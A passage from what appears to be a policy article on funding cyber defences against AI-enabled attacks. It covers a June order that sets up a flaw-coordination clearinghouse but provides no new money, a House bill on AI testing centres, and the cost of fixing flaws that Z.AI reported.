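**Funding defence.** Better defences work against every attacker, including those who use closed models or no AI at all, and they don't require anyone to find or recall a file. The June order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. But it provides no new money, and only has officials check whether existing grant programmes have funds to spare. A House bill would create centres for testing AI models and order an audit of open-source security, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

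Some of this work is cheap. Maintainers might need 9,700 hours to deal with the flaws Z.AI reported, which would cost just under $1 million at $100 an hour. Replacing old hospital equipment that nobody can update would cost far more, and no software fix will stop a pensioner from believing a well-written scam message. Taxpayers could also object on principle to covering costs that developers and modifiers helped to create. A levy on large developers could partly answer that objection, but modifiers would still pay nothing.
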